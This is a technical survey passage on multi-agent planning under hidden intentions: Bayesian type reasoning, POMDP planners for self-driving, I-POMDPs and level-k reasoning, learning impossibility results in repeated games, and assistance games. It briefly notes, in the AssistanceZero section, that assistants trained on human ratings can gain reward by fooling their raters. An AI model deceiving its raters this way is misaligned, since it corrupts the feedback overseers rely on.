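Unlike many learning agents, HBA doesn't need a separate rule for exploration, such as occasionally trying a random action. An action that reveals something useful leads to better choices later, and the recursion already counts the value of those choices. *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains* (Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra, 1998) makes the same point about POMDPs, where the planner treats acting and gathering information alike.

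This works only if the list contains the true type and the planner looks far enough ahead. At β = 0.5, a planner that looks one step ahead calculates no benefit from watching the partner. Albrecht and colleagues say that deliberate exploration can still be worthwhile when the planner has a limited horizon or learns new types during play.

The main drawback is that the computation grows exponentially with the number of rounds. If the planner has two goals and the partner two possible steps, each round multiplies the number of futures by four. With three partners instead of one, each round multiplies it by 16. To limit this growth, the planner can stop the recursion at a fixed depth, or it can draw many types from its belief, simulate a future with each, and average the results. Sampling spends little time on unlikely futures, but it can miss a rare, disastrous one.

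Albrecht tested HBA in level-based foraging, a simulated grid world where agents collect items, some of which need several agents. HBA was more flexible and efficient there than several alternatives. Visitors to a science exhibition also played repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and Rock-Paper-Scissors against it. In these games, HBA was as efficient as the alternative algorithms and had a significantly higher welfare and winning rate.

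### How the prior interacts with depth

In Albrecht and colleagues' 78 two-player games, looking further ahead sometimes reduced the prior's lasting effect on payoffs. A planner that looked far enough ahead could detect that its prior had led it into a poor opening and change its play to get a better outcome.

In other cases, looking further ahead made the prior matter more. Some types behave alike at first and differ only later, so a short-sighted planner opens the same way whatever its prior. A planner that looks far enough ahead to include these differences may choose an opening that suits the types it considers likely. This can also happen with the two robots. Suppose β = 1 and each step of waiting carries a penalty of 0.045. A planner that has to commit at once goes to A whether it gives the partner a 30 or a 50 percent chance of wanting A. A planner that looks two steps ahead also goes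 straight to A at 30 percent, but it waits at 50 percent. An engineer therefore can't assume that a slightly longer horizon makes the prior less important.

Albrecht and colleagues also tried computing priors from the payoffs. Their utility prior favours types against which the planner could do well. It weights each type by the tenth power of the payoff the planner would earn against it over five rounds of optimal play, so a type that would yield 15 points gets about nine times the weight of one that would yield 12.

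The utility prior gave the planner higher payoffs than equal probabilities did, fairly consistently across the games, even though the planner's prior has no influence on the opponent's actual type. A prior that favoured types likely to do well themselves raised the opponent's payoffs and the total. Concentrating the probability on a random half of the types had no consistent effect, so the results depended on which types the prior favoured. Albrecht and colleagues suggest that these priors work as a form of optimism, in which the planner starts as if it had met a convenient partner, benefits if it has, and otherwise corrects itself within a few rounds.

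Optimism is reasonable in these games because a bad opening does little harm. The worst outcome of a round scores 1, the best scores 4, and many more rounds follow. Optimism would be a poor way to choose a prior for a car approaching a pedestrian, because the car may have no chance to recover from a mistake.

### Intention as a hidden state

Planners for driving usually represent intentions as part of the hidden state of a POMDP. In *Intention-Aware Online POMDP Planning for Autonomous Driving in a Crowd*, Bai, Cai and colleagues (2015) tested an early example on a self-driving golf cart in a busy university plaza. The cart could observe each pedestrian's position but had to infer their intention, which was either to walk to a destination, such as a shop entrance or the bus stop, or to stand still. In the model, pedestrians walked straight towards their destinations with a little random variation.

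Bai and colleagues explain why a planner needs to look ahead, using the example of a car approaching a pedestrian on a sidewalk. The car estimates a probability of 0.51 that the pedestrian will stay there and 0.49 that the pedestrian will cross. If it acts on the more likely intention, it accelerates to pass. The pedestrian then starts to turn, the probability of crossing rises to 0.65, and the car brakes, but it is now going too fast to stop in time.

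Two mistakes contribute to this accident. The car did not account for the stakes, since a 49 percent chance of hitting somebody far outweighs a few seconds saved. It also did not account for how soon it would know more. Weighing the possible outcomes by their probabilities corrects the first mistake, but only look-ahead shows that holding the current speed for a moment has little downside and leaves both options open.

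The golf cart's planner chose whether to accelerate, maintain speed or slow down, and a separate path planner handled the steering. Even when the speed planner tracked only the six nearest pedestrians and rounded their positions to half a metre, each action could lead to about 10^31 different observations, so the planner could not consider them all.

The planner used an algorithm called DESPOT, which samples a limited number of scenarios. Each scenario fixes everybody's destination and the outcome of every chance event, so within a scenario each sequence of actions leads to exactly one future. With 100 scenarios and three possible actions, for example, there are at most 300 futures after one step. The number still grows with each further action, so DESPOT also skips branches that cannot beat the best plan found so far. The planner looked up to 90 steps ahead and chose a new action three times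 a second.

In one test, a pedestrian walking across the plaza stopped to make a phone call. Standing still became the most likely intention, but the cart kept slowing down because there was still a substantial chance that the person would walk on. It accelerated only once that chance was small.

Bai and colleagues then ran more than 10,000 simulated trials with recorded pedestrian movements. They compared the planner with a simple controller that chose its speed from the distance to the nearest pedestrian:

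| | POMDP planner | Simple controller |
|---|---|---|
| Near-miss rate | 0.43% | 1.92% |
| Time to destination | 38.6 s | 48.4 s |
| Total speed changes | 6.3 | 7.9 |

The planner was safer and faster than the simple controller. But the controller uses neither intentions nor look-ahead, so the comparison doesn't show how much each contributes. Bai and colleagues call for a better understanding of the gap between POMDP planning and faster, greedier methods.

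Later planners added to the hidden state and the choice of actions. In *Closing the Planning-Learning Loop with Application to Autonomous Driving* (2021), the hidden state includes each road user's intended route and whether they are paying attention, since a distracted driver won't swerve to avoid a collision. *Intention-Aware Navigation in Crowds with Extended-Space POMDP Planning* (2022) found that a vehicle reaches its destination faster if the POMDP controls its heading as well as its speed. The basic design remains in use. In *HyPlan* (2025), the car can't see other road users' goals, but it can see their positions unless something blocks its view. *Multimodal Belief-Space Covariance Steering with Active Probing and Influence for Interactive Driving* (2026) also keeps a belief over a set of possible intentions, and adds manoeuvres that prompt a driver to reveal their intention when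 it is unclear.

### The QMDP shortcut

A much cheaper method is QMDP, which goes back to Littman, Cassandra and Kaelbling (1995), in *Learning Policies for Partially Observable Environments*. The planner works out how good each action would be if it knew the hidden state, and averages these values using its belief:

Q(belief, a) = Σ P(state) × Q(state, a)

This amounts to assuming that all uncertainty disappears after the next action. The planner then does not need to track how its belief would change, and can solve a simple, fully observable problem for each possible state.

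QMDP assumes the partner's goal will be known after the next action, so it places no value on the information an action reveals. Suppose a robot can hover behind a wall, where it sees nothing, or hover where it can see its partner, for a reward 0.02 lower. A robot using QMDP stays behind the wall, because the method assumes it will learn the goal in both cases.

QMDP can also overvalue waiting. In the two-robot example, it values a one-step wait at 0.90 minus the delay penalty, but the true value at β = 1 is 0.74 minus the penalty. If the penalty is 0.10 per step, QMDP therefore waits when it should commit. After that step it is still uncertain, but it again assumes the next step will remove the uncertainty. It keeps waiting until the partner has taken two more steps towards one building than the other, which takes 3.3 steps on average. After the delay penalties it earns about 0.50, compared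 with 0.70 for committing at once.

Sutton and Barto's slides for their reinforcement learning textbook note that QMDP can't produce policies that act to gain information but can still work surprisingly well. QMDP works well in driving, for example. *Vec-QMDP* (Jin, Dong and colleagues, 2026) uses a neural network to predict several possible paths for every nearby road user, then samples 64 scenarios from these predictions. The car chooses among nine two-second manoeuvres, which combine three routes with the option of shifting a metre left or right. For each first manoeuvre, the planner finds the best continuation in every scenario separately, up to eight seconds ahead, and averages the results. Because the scenarios don't interact after the first manoeuvre, a processor can work on many of them in parallel.

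Jin and colleagues tested the planner on nuPlan, a driving simulator based on recorded traffic. They compared it with Hi-Drive and HyP-DESPOT, two planners that do track how the belief changes. The table shows scores out of 100 on 272 difficult scenes, with other road users either reacting to the car or repeating their recorded movements:

| Planner | Score, others react | Score, others repeat recording | Planning time |
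|---|---|---|---|
| Hi-Drive | 83.1 | 81.2 | 503 ms |
| HyP-DESPOT | 82.8 | 81.8 | 259 ms |
| Vec-QMDP | 84.2 | 82.8 | 14 ms |

Vec-QMDP scored slightly higher than HyP-DESPOT in a small fraction of the time, which shows that a fast search with a crude assumption can beat a slow search with a better one. The crude assumption may still have lowered Vec-QMDP's score, but this can't be seen in the table because Vec-QMDP also examined about 155 times as many simulated branches per millisecond.

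The car also gets new information without planning for it, since it observes the traffic and replans continually. Replanning helps less when the car has to take a specific action to learn what it needs to know. Jin and colleagues therefore added a reward for reducing uncertainty and tested this on RockSample, a standard problem in which a robot has to check which rocks are valuable before collecting them. The modified planner scored 16.8, compared with 13.4 for DESPOT, and took 4 milliseconds instead of 661.

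Within each scenario, the other road users follow their predicted paths whatever the car does. The planner can account for a driver slowing down, but not for a driver slowing down because the car has pulled out.

### Preparing responses in advance

Another way to avoid a long search is to do most of the computation during training. In *Theory of Mind Guided Strategy Adaptation for Zero-Shot Coordination*, Ni, Stepputtis and colleagues (2026) train several specialist policies, and the agent switches between them according to what its partner seems to intend. "Zero-shot" means that the agent has not practised with this partner.

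The usual alternative is to train one policy with a varied pool of partners. Ni and colleagues argue that such a policy tends to settle on behaviour that works tolerably with everyone instead of learning to adapt. They illustrate this with a guessing game of 16 rounds. In each round, Alice sees a number from 1 to 4 and sends Bob one of four letters. Bob gains a point for guessing the number, loses a point for a wrong guess, and scores zero if he passes. He then learns the number. Different Alices use different codes, so Bob must work out which one is in use. With few Alices in training, a single policy did about as well as switching between specialists, but it fell behind as the pool grew.

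For the cooking game *Overcooked*, Ni and colleagues trained ten pairs of agents, giving each agent random extra rewards so that the pairs developed different habits. They then grouped the pairs by how well their members worked with each other's partners. For example, if two pairs each score 200, but the new pairs formed by swapping partners score only 50 and 70, the similarity of the original pairs is (50 + 70) / (200 + 200), or 0.3. An algorithm chose the number of groups, and they trained one specialist policy for each group.

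To recognise its partner, the agent uses neural networks that predict what the partner will do next, such as picking up an onion or delivering a dish. Each group has its own network, and a general network is trained on all the groups. At every step, the agent finds the group network whose predictions so far have been closest to the general network's, and uses the specialist for that group. Before it has seen the partner do anything, it picks a specialist at random.

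Ni and colleagues tested the method in seven kitchens with ten new simulated partners. It equalled or beat the single policy in six of the kitchens when the agents could see the whole kitchen, and in all seven when they could see only part of it. It also had the highest average score of all the methods tested, apart from a reference agent that had trained with the partner. Removing either the grouping or the recognition of partners lowered the score. The average was similar when intentions were described more coarsely, with 11 or 6 possible intentions instead of 44, and even when single moves replaced intentions.

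A method that updates its beliefs about the partner with Bayes' rule matched the reference agent's actions more often than Ni and colleagues' method did but scored lower overall, so agreement on single actions is not a reliable measure of cooperation.

Choosing a specialist this way takes very little computation, but the agent acts on the closest match even when the margin is narrow, and never considers waiting or testing its guess. The agent did best when it used everything it had seen since the start of the episode instead of only recent steps, as one would expect with partners whose policies are fixed. If a partner were adjusting to the agent, the partner's early behaviour could become a poor guide to what it would do next.

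## Planning when the other agents also reason about the planner

So far the partner has mostly pursued its own goal while the planner watched, but the partner may be watching the planner too. In the two-robot example, which building the planner should choose depends on where the partner will go, which depends on where the partner expects the planner to go, and so on without end.

One way to stop this regress is to assume that a level-0 robot doesn't reason about the other robot and treats it as equally likely to go to either building. The level-0 robot therefore goes to A. A level-1 robot expects a level-0 partner, so it goes to B. A level-2 robot expects a level-1 partner, so it goes to A, and the choice alternates with each further level.

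When a level-0 robot meets a level-1 robot, the first goes to A and the second goes to B, and they receive 1.0 and 0.8. Two level-1 robots both go to B and receive 0.2 each, less than the 0.4 that two level-0 robots each receive at A. So deeper reasoning helps only if the planner is right about how deeply its partner reasons.

### Beliefs about beliefs

Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi built this kind of reasoning into the interactive POMDP, or I-POMDP. Each hidden state in an I-POMDP combines a physical state with a model of the other agent. The model can be a simple rule, such as acting at random. It can also be a type, which describes what the agent believes, wants, can see and can do. The planner uses the type to predict the agent's actions, assuming the agent will act optimally given these. The other agent's beliefs may be about the planner, so the planner can have beliefs about what others believe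 about it.

Neither agent can see the other's model or change it directly. The planner can influence what the other agent believes only through actions the other agent observes.

A program could only approximate the solution if nesting were unlimited, so Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi stop at a chosen level. A level-0 agent has beliefs only about the physical world and treats other agents as noise, which makes its problem an ordinary POMDP. A level-1 agent also has beliefs about level-0 agents, a level-2 agent has beliefs about agents at levels 0 and 1, and so on. The planner solves the lowest level first because each level supplies the predictions the next one needs.

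Their example is a two-player tiger game. Both agents face the same doors, and whenever either opens one, the tiger moves behind a randomly chosen door. Besides growls, each agent hears creaks that indicate with 90 percent accuracy whether the other has opened a door, and which one.

Suppose the planner gives the tiger a 50 percent chance of being on the left and knows that the other agent does too. The planner listens and updates its belief in three steps:

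1. It solves the other agent's decision problem. At 50–50 the best action is to listen, so the planner predicts that the other agent will listen.
2. It works out what the other agent might hear. After a growl on the left, the other agent would give the left door a probability of 0.85, and after a growl on the right, 0.15.
3. It corrects these predictions using what it hears itself, in this case a growl on the left and no creak.

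| Tiger | Other agent's probability for "left" | Predicted | After the planner hears the growl |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 0.85 | 0.425 | 0.72 |
| Left | 0.15 | 0.075 | 0.13 |
| Right | 0.85 | 0.075 | 0.02 |
| Right | 0.15 | 0.425 | 0.13 |

The planner is now 85 percent sure that the tiger is on the left, just as it would be if it were alone. It also knows there is about a 75 percent chance that the other agent thinks the left is more likely. If both listen again and the planner hears a second growl on the left, there is a 70 percent chance that the other agent has also heard two growls on the left. The other agent may then be about to open the right-hand door, which would move the tiger and make the planner's evidence useless.

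Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi compared this I-POMDP planner with an ordinary POMDP planner that treats the other agent as noise and assumes it opens each door 10 percent of the time. With one step left, the two planners do equally well. With two steps left, the I-POMDP planner does better because it accounts for the other agent acting differently on the last step. With three steps left, it also benefits from tracking the other agent's belief. In one case, it predicts a 97 percent chance that the other agent will listen, compared with the noise model's fixed 80 percent.

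### Three sources of cost

Hoang and Low (2013), in *Towards Practical Planning to Predict and Exploit Intentions*, describe three "curses" that make I-POMDPs expensive to solve.

The curse of dimensionality arises because the other agent's belief can take infinitely many values, which creates infinitely many hidden states. Approximate methods consider only some of these beliefs, but the number can still be huge. In a test with 10 physical states, an established method had to handle 66,110 combined states to plan two steps ahead and almost 1.6 million to plan three steps ahead, at which point it ran out of memory.

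The curse of history, which also affects ordinary POMDPs, is that the number of possible plans grows exponentially with the number of steps. The curse of nested reasoning makes the other two worse. Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi calculate that if the planner considers M models at each level, planning at level l requires solving on the order of M^l POMDPs. With ten models at each of three levels, this is about a thousand POMDPs.

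### Predicting the partner level by level

Hoang and Low's cheaper method, the nested MDP, assumes that all agents see the whole state. The planner then doesn't need to track anyone's beliefs about the world. A level-0 agent assumes that the other agent picks every action with equal probability. At level k, the planner predicts the other agent's action v in state s by averaging over all the lower levels:

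P_k(v | s) = Σ p(i) × π_i(v | s), for i from 0 to k − 1

Here π_i(v | s) is the probability that a level-i agent takes action v, and p(i) is the planner's probability that the other agent reasons at level i. If the planner has no information about the other agent's level, it treats the levels as equally likely. An agent with several equally good actions picks one at random.

The planner then finds its best action u by working backwards from the end. With h + 1 steps left, the value of a state is

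U_k(s, h + 1) = max over u of Σ P_k(v | s) × [r(s, u, v) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, u, v) × U_k(s′, h)]

where r is the immediate reward, the first sum covers the other agent's actions and the second covers the possible next states s′.

For the two robots, with all lower levels equally likely, this gives:

| Planner's level | Predicted chance that the partner goes to A | Planner's choice |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | A |
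| 1 | 1.00 | B |
| 2 | 0.50 | A |
| 3 | 0.67 | Either |
| 4 | 0.63 | A |
| 5 | 0.70 | B |

At higher levels the prediction approaches 2/3, the probability of A in the equilibrium where both robots randomise. If the average is below 2/3, a robot at the next level chooses A, which raises it, and if the average is above 2/3, the robot chooses B, which lowers it. The planner's choice therefore keeps switching between A and B as the level increases, even though the prediction converges.

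A level-k planner has to solve 2k − 1 simpler problems before its own, because it needs the other agent's policy at every level below k and its own policy at every level below k − 1. It solves each problem once and reuses the answer. The total time is proportional to k × h × |S|², where h is the horizon and |S| is the number of states, so it grows linearly with both the depth k and the horizon.

Hoang and Low then extend the method to planners that cannot see the whole state. Their I-POMDP Lite puts the nested MDP's predictions into an ordinary POMDP as a fixed table. After action u and observation o, the planner updates its belief b as follows:

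b′(s′) ∝ P(o | s′, u) × Σ P(s′ | s, u, v) × P_k(v | s) × b(s)

where the sum covers every previous state s and every action v. The belief is only about physical states, because the table already says what the other agent would do in each of them. If the planner samples |B| beliefs to plan from, the total time is proportional to h × |S| × (k × |S| + |B|²). On a problem with 100 states, planning 100 steps ahead took about six and a half hours. The I-POMDP method could not plan even two steps ahead in 12 hours.

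The table is accurate only if the other agent knows the state almost exactly. Hoang and Low prove that a level-0 agent values its actions almost the same whether or not it can fully see the state, if it is nearly certain of the state and the results of actions and observations are almost deterministic. The tiger game violates these conditions. An agent that could see the tiger would open the safe door at every step, so a planner using I-POMDP Lite would expect the tiger to move constantly. The planner would never be more than 85 percent sure where the tiger is, and would keep listening forever. A later section covers how much such prediction errors can reduce the planner's reward.

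### How many levels are worth modelling

Hoang and Low tested levels 0, 1 and 2 at a simulated intersection on a 7-by-7 grid. The planner's car drives north while another car drives east, and each can slow down, go forward at two speeds, or move diagonally. The penalty is 1 per action for delay and 100 for a collision. Over 800 crossings, they calculated an average loss in which one percentage point of accidents counts as much as taking twice the minimum time.

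The level-1 and level-2 planners both had lower costs than the level-0 planner, but Hoang and Low draw no conclusion about whether level 2 was better than level 1. The test was poorly suited to showing a benefit from deeper reasoning because the "human" driver was close to the level-0 driver that a level-1 planner expects. It was a script that looked one step ahead, assumed that the planner's car moved at random, and usually chose an action unlikely to cause a crash.

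The nested MDP builds on the cognitive hierarchy model of Camerer, Ho and Chong (2004), who found that an average of 1.5 steps of reasoning fits people's choices in many laboratory games. They count choosing at random as zero steps, so 1.5 steps falls between levels 0 and 1 in Hoang and Low's numbering. This suggests that a planner dealing with people will rarely benefit from reasoning beyond level 2, though driving may differ from laboratory games.

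Adding levels hardly changed I-POMDP Lite's total planning time when it planned ten steps ahead, so computing time is not a strong reason to stop at a low level. The greater risk is overestimating the partner, as when a level-2 robot expects a level-1 partner, meets a level-0 one, and joins it at building A. Spreading the probability over several levels reduces this risk. The planner could also treat each level as a type and learn which one fits, but some levels are hard to tell apart because they lead to the same choice, as levels 0, 2 and 4 do in the table above by all going to A.

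### When agents can learn to predict each other

Two agents that interact for long enough might learn to predict each other without knowing anything about levels. Kalai and Lehrer (1993), in *Rational Learning Leads to Nash Equilibrium*, give conditions under which this happens. Their players repeat a game forever. Each player knows its own payoffs, has beliefs about the others' strategies, and maximises its expected payoff. A strategy specifies a response to every possible history, so it includes how a player learns.

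The main condition, absolute continuity, is that any set of histories with positive probability under the players' actual strategies must also have positive probability under each player's beliefs. This holds if each player gives some probability, however small, to the strategies the others are actually using. Bayesian updating then brings the players' predictions arbitrarily close to the truth, and their play comes to resemble a Nash equilibrium. A prediction is accurate here if its probabilities are right, so a player facing a fair coin only has to learn that it is fair.

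According to Albrecht and colleagues, Doshi and Gmytrasiewicz extended the convergence result to I-POMDPs in 2006. But two I-POMDP planners at the same level are likely to violate the condition. A level-1 planner considers only simple rules and level-0 partners, so it gives no probability to a level-1 partner unless one of these models happens to behave the same way.

### When they cannot

*Prediction, Optimization, and Learning in Repeated Games* (Nachbar, 1996) shows that this problem is much more general. Its main example is matching pennies, in which one player wants the two choices to match and the other wants them to differ. The guard and the burglar from an earlier section play this game, with the guard trying to match.

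Suppose the guard and the burglar each think that the other either always goes to A, always goes to B, or flips a coin every night. With these beliefs, each can learn to predict any of the three strategies. After the first night, though, the guard's best response is to keep going where the burglar was, and the burglar's is to keep going where the guard wasn't. Neither considered that the other might react in this way.

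If both start at A, the guard stays there and the burglar moves to B and stays there. The guard has seen the burglar at A once and at B every night since, which only the coin can explain. Because a coin flip can't be predicted, the guard sees no reason to move and misses the burglar every night after the first.

Nachbar's theorem covers two-player games that repeat forever with discounted payoffs, in which neither player has a weakly dominant action, meaning one that is at least as good as the alternatives whatever the other player does. It concerns sets of strategies that are "neutral" in the following sense:

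- The set does not depend on the payoffs.
- It treats both players alike, and treats actions alike apart from their names.
- It includes trivial variants of its strategies, such as one that goes to B whenever the original goes to A.
- Giving a player more actions does not shrink that player's set.
- For every strategy that randomises, it includes a deterministic one that takes only actions the randomising one might take.

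If the players are impatient enough, no beliefs let both of them learn to predict every combination of strategies in such a set and also have a best response within it. In many games, including matching pennies and rock-paper-scissors, this is true however patient the players are. This is because, for any deterministic strategy in one player's set, the other player's set contains a strategy that it does badly against in every round. A player who could learn to predict that opposing strategy would not stick with the losing one.

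Standard limits on complexity, such as remembering only the last ten rounds, produce neutral sets of strategies. So if two planners each consider every strategy up to some level of complexity, the best plan for at least one of them may be too complicated for the other to have considered. Adding more complicated strategies makes the best plan more complicated too. Considering every possible strategy doesn't help either, because no planner can learn to predict them all. For any method of forecasting a choice between A and B, some strategy always takes the action that was forecast as less likely.

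Nachbar's theorem shows that careful beliefs and optimal play don't guarantee successful prediction, but it doesn't imply that prediction will fail in any particular game. *The Possibility of Bayesian Learning in Repeated Games* (Norman, 2022) shows that to converge to an equilibrium, players need to be able to learn only optimal play, not every strategy in the set. This is possible in many of the games the theorem covers, including coordination games, which is encouraging for agents that want to cooperate. For example, if the two robots have split up and each expects the other to stay at its current building, both will stay and both predictions will be correct.

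Foster and Young (2001), in *On the Impossibility of Predicting the Behavior of Rational Agents*, prove a stronger result for games of conflict, with no restrictions on what the players believe or how they learn. It applies under these conditions:

- Two players repeat a game that is almost zero-sum and has finitely many actions. In every equilibrium of the exact zero-sum version, both players use all their actions with positive probability.
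- Before play starts, independent random draws from a continuous distribution over a small range shift each payoff. Both players know the distribution, but each sees only its own payoffs.
- The players are perfectly rational and may discount the future at any rate. They learn about each other only from observed actions.

If the range is small enough, then for almost every draw of the payoffs it is certain that at least one player never learns to predict the other and that play never settles close to an equilibrium. A player never learns to predict if the average squared error of its forecasts does not shrink to zero.

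The argument is easiest to follow for players who care only about the current round. If the guard is certain to go to A, a burglar who predicts this will go to B, and a guard who predicts that will go to B as well. So if both predict accurately, at least one of them must be choosing at random. But a perfectly rational burglar randomises only if both buildings are exactly equally good. For example, if the burglar predicts a 12.7 percent chance that the guard will go to A, only very particular payoffs make the two buildings equal, and the probability of drawing such payoffs is zero. The same is true of every other prediction the burglar could make from a finite history.

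This proof assumes perfect rationality, so it does not cover a softmax agent, which randomises whenever two options are close in value. An outside observer may also see regular behaviour even when the players can't predict each other. If the guard and the burglar each respond to how often the other has visited each building, their long-run frequencies approach those of the equilibrium, although each nearly always has a definite building to go to next.

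### Peers that are still learning

A planner can also misjudge a partner by assuming that the partner already understands the planner. In *Peer-Aware Cost Estimation in Nonlinear General-Sum Dynamic Games*, Soltanian and Zhang (2026) study pairs of agents, each with a private number, such as a target position or level of aggressiveness. Each agent sees the physical state and the other's actions, and tries to estimate the other's number while acting.

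Suppose each driver's speed equals its own boldness minus half of what it thinks the other's boldness is. The planner's boldness is 8 and the partner's is 6, but the partner thinks the planner's is only 2, so the partner drives at 6 − 1 = 5. A planner that assumes the partner knows the planner's true boldness will think the partner subtracted 4, and will estimate the partner's boldness at 5 + 4 = 9.

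The partner may be making the same mistake about the planner, so each one's error adds to the other's. In this example the errors eventually shrink toward zero, because each driver's speed depends more on its own boldness than on its estimate of the other's. If the drivers subtracted twice their estimates instead of half, the errors would usually grow, however small the learning rate.

Soltanian and Zhang's algorithm, N-PACE, avoids this by also estimating what the peer currently believes about the planner. At each step, the planner

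1. chooses its action using its own true number and its estimate of the peer's,
2. predicts the peer's action from its estimate of the peer's number and its estimate of what the peer believes,
3. compares this prediction with what the peer did, and corrects its estimate of the peer's number,
4. applies the peer's learning rule to its own action, to work out how the peer's belief has changed.

The correction in step 3 is

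new estimate = old estimate − α × (predicted action − observed action) × slope

where α is the learning rate and the slope is how much the predicted action changes per unit of the estimate. In the driving example, the planner would know that the partner had subtracted only 1, so its estimate would approach 6.

If both agents know each other's learning rule and starting estimates, they calculate the same pair of estimates throughout. They then don't need deeper nesting, because each already knows what the other believes. Bayesian Delegation achieves something similar when each cook estimates its own role using only what everyone can see.

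Soltanian and Zhang prove that N-PACE's estimates converge if the learning rate is small enough, each agent's action depends linearly on its own number, and the agents' actions keep revealing information. The linear relationship is common when the number is a target position. With noisy observations, a constant learning rate leaves some error. Under the same assumptions about the agents' actions, methods that treat the peer as fully informed can fail to converge no matter what the learning rate is.

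In one simulation, two agents landed a spacecraft together. One controlled its angle and knew only the horizontal target, while the other controlled its thrust and knew only the vertical target. With N-PACE, they landed closer to the target and both achieved lower values on their cost functions than when each assumed that the other knew everything.

A larger test had two cars meet at an intersection 300 times, with the aggressiveness of each drawn at random:

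| Method used by both cars | Collisions | Average time to cross |
|---|---|---|
| Both know each other's aggressiveness | 0 | 1.50 s |
| Each assumes the other is fully informed | 13 | 1.59 s |
| Each plans for the worst possible peer | 2 | 1.65 s |
| N-PACE | 4 | 1.60 s |
| N-PACE with signalling | 0 | 1.50 s |

Modelling the peer as a learner reduced collisions from 13 to 4 but did not make the cars faster. Planning for the worst case was about as safe as N-PACE but slower. When each car also chose its actions to correct the other's estimate (last row), the cars did nearly as well as those with full information.

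Soltanian and Zhang tested N-PACE in a lane-merging simulation where each car's assumption about the other's starting estimate was wrong by up to 70 percent. The estimates still converged in all 50 runs, but began to diverge when the errors were larger. In all of these experiments, the peers were programs with a learning rule that the planner knew at least approximately. The learning rules of human drivers are generally unknown, and Soltanian and Zhang leave inferring them to future work.

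## Acting so that intentions become clear

So far the planner has mostly inferred intentions from whatever its partner happened to do, but agents can also act to make intentions clearer. In the two-robot example, suppose the planner takes one step towards A before its partner has chosen a building. If the partner has the same payoffs and assumes β = 1, its belief that the planner wants A rises to 0.73. This is above 2/3, so the partner goes to B and leaves A to the planner. A step along a street that leads to both buildings might have brought the planner just as close to A, but would not have shown which building it wanted.

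### Helping someone whose goal is hidden

An assistance game is a model of one agent helping another. A person and a helper act in the same environment and receive the same reward, but the reward depends on a goal, θ, that only the person knows. Both try to maximise

E[Σ γ^t × R(state, person's action, helper's action; θ)]

Here E is the average over possible goals and chance events, the sum covers every step t, and γ is the discount factor. The helper can base its choices only on the states and actions it has seen. Because the helper and the person share the reward, the helper has a reason to learn the goal and the person has a reason to reveal it. For any fixed policy the person follows, the helper faces a POMDP whose hidden state includes the goal.

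*AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein et al., 2025) proposes assistance games as an alternative to the usual way of training AI assistants, which rewards responses that people rate highly. An assistant trained on ratings can increase its reward by fooling its raters. This doesn't work in an assistance game, because the reward depends on the person's actual goal.

Researchers had previously solved assistance games with fewer than 20 possible goals. Laidlaw and colleagues built one with about 10^400 possible goals, based on the video game Minecraft. The person builds a house in a space of 11 by 10 by 10 blocks, following a plan that the helper can't see. The reward is 1 for each correct change to a block and −1 for each wrong one. The helper can do some tasks, such as digging the foundation, with little knowledge of the plan, but needs to know much more to add the final decorations.

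They first tried PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, which has to learn to predict the goal and to act on its predictions at the same time. Early in training, most of the helper's changes are wrong, so it learns to build almost nothing. AssistanceZero separates predicting from acting. It extends AlphaZero, which learned chess and Go by playing itself and combines a neural network with a search through possible future moves. The AssistanceZero network also predicts rewards and the person's next actions, and the search uses these predictions to plan under uncertainty.

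The table shows results over 1,000 test runs with houses the helpers had not seen in training. The "person" was a program trained to imitate people.

| Helper | House completed | Blocks the person placed or broke | Share of house built by helper |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70.8% | 200 | – |
| PPO, best version | 74.1% | 191 | 7.2% |
| AssistanceZero | 79.8% | 158 | 27.0% |

AssistanceZero did equally well when Laidlaw and colleagues turned off the search after training, so the search seems to matter mainly for learning.

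In a study, 16 participants needed significantly fewer actions with this helper than without one. They rated it far more helpful than an assistant trained by imitation, and nearly as helpful as an expert human. It also learned from corrections. In one case, it built the walls too tall, and after the person broke a single block, the helper removed the rest of the excess.

### A ceiling on what the helper can infer

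To learn from a broken block, a helper needs a model of how people choose their actions. Inverse planning usually assumes that the person acts as if alone. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fernández Fisac, 2026) shows that a helper that assumes this can be impossible to correct.

In their example, a person and a robot build one of two shapes from four blocks. They have already stacked one block on another. The low shape needs both remaining blocks at the side, while the tall shape needs one at the side and one on top. Only the person knows which shape to build. The person places the third block, and the robot places the fourth.

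Someone building the low shape alone would always place the next block at the side. Someone building the tall shape alone could place either block first, and so would choose the side half the time. If the robot's prior for the low shape is b, its belief after seeing a block at the side is

P(low | side) = b / (b + ½(1 − b)) = 2b / (1 + b)

A prior of 0.2 therefore rises only to 0.33, and the robot puts the last block on top, which completes the tall shape. If the person instead starts with the top, the robot becomes certain that they want the tall shape and adds the block at the side. The person gets the tall shape in both cases whenever b is below 1/3, because the belief then stays below one half. Assuming a more rational person doesn't help, since the formula already assumes a perfectly rational one.

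A ceiling of this kind appears whenever every good action for one goal is also a good action for another.

Lazarski and Fernández Fisac leave out moves that fit neither shape, such as placing a block far away. They argue that a robot seeing such a move would typically lose confidence and stop. A real person could use such a move to prevent the wrong shape, but it wouldn't get the right one built.

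### How expecting informative actions removes the ceiling

A robot can avoid the ceiling by assuming that the person chooses actions partly to inform it. It does this with nested reasoning like that in the previous section. It imagines a person who predicts how a simpler robot would respond to each move, where the simpler robot assumes that people act as if alone and chooses by softmax. With a prior of 0.2 and β = 1 for the simpler robot, the imagined person can expect the following rewards, counting 1 for each correct block and −1 for each wrong one:

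| Person's goal | Person starts at the side | Person starts on top |
|---|---|---|
| Low shape | 0.68 | −0.24 |
| Tall shape | 1.32 | 1.76 |

A person who wants the tall shape now has a reason to start on top, because that tells the simpler robot which shape to build. If the person starts at the side, that robot might add another block there. So a block at the side indicates the low shape, and a block on top indicates the tall one. If the person is perfectly rational, the better robot is certain of the goal after one move, whatever its prior.

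This depends on the simpler robot sometimes making mistakes. If it always took its best action, a person who wanted the tall shape would get 2 from either move, and one who wanted the low shape would get 0 from either. The person would have no reason to prefer one move, so their choice wouldn't signal which shape they wanted.

The signal also weakens if the person is less than perfectly rational. With the values in the table, a block at the side raises the robot's belief in the low shape from 0.2 to only 0.31 if the person's β is 1, compared with 0.53 at β = 3 and 0.71 at β = 5.

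Lazarski and Fernández Fisac prove that this method is optimal for a class of assistance games they call action-separable. A game belongs to this class, at a given state and prior, if it meets two conditions:

- For every goal, the imagined person's best actions differ from the best actions for every other goal.
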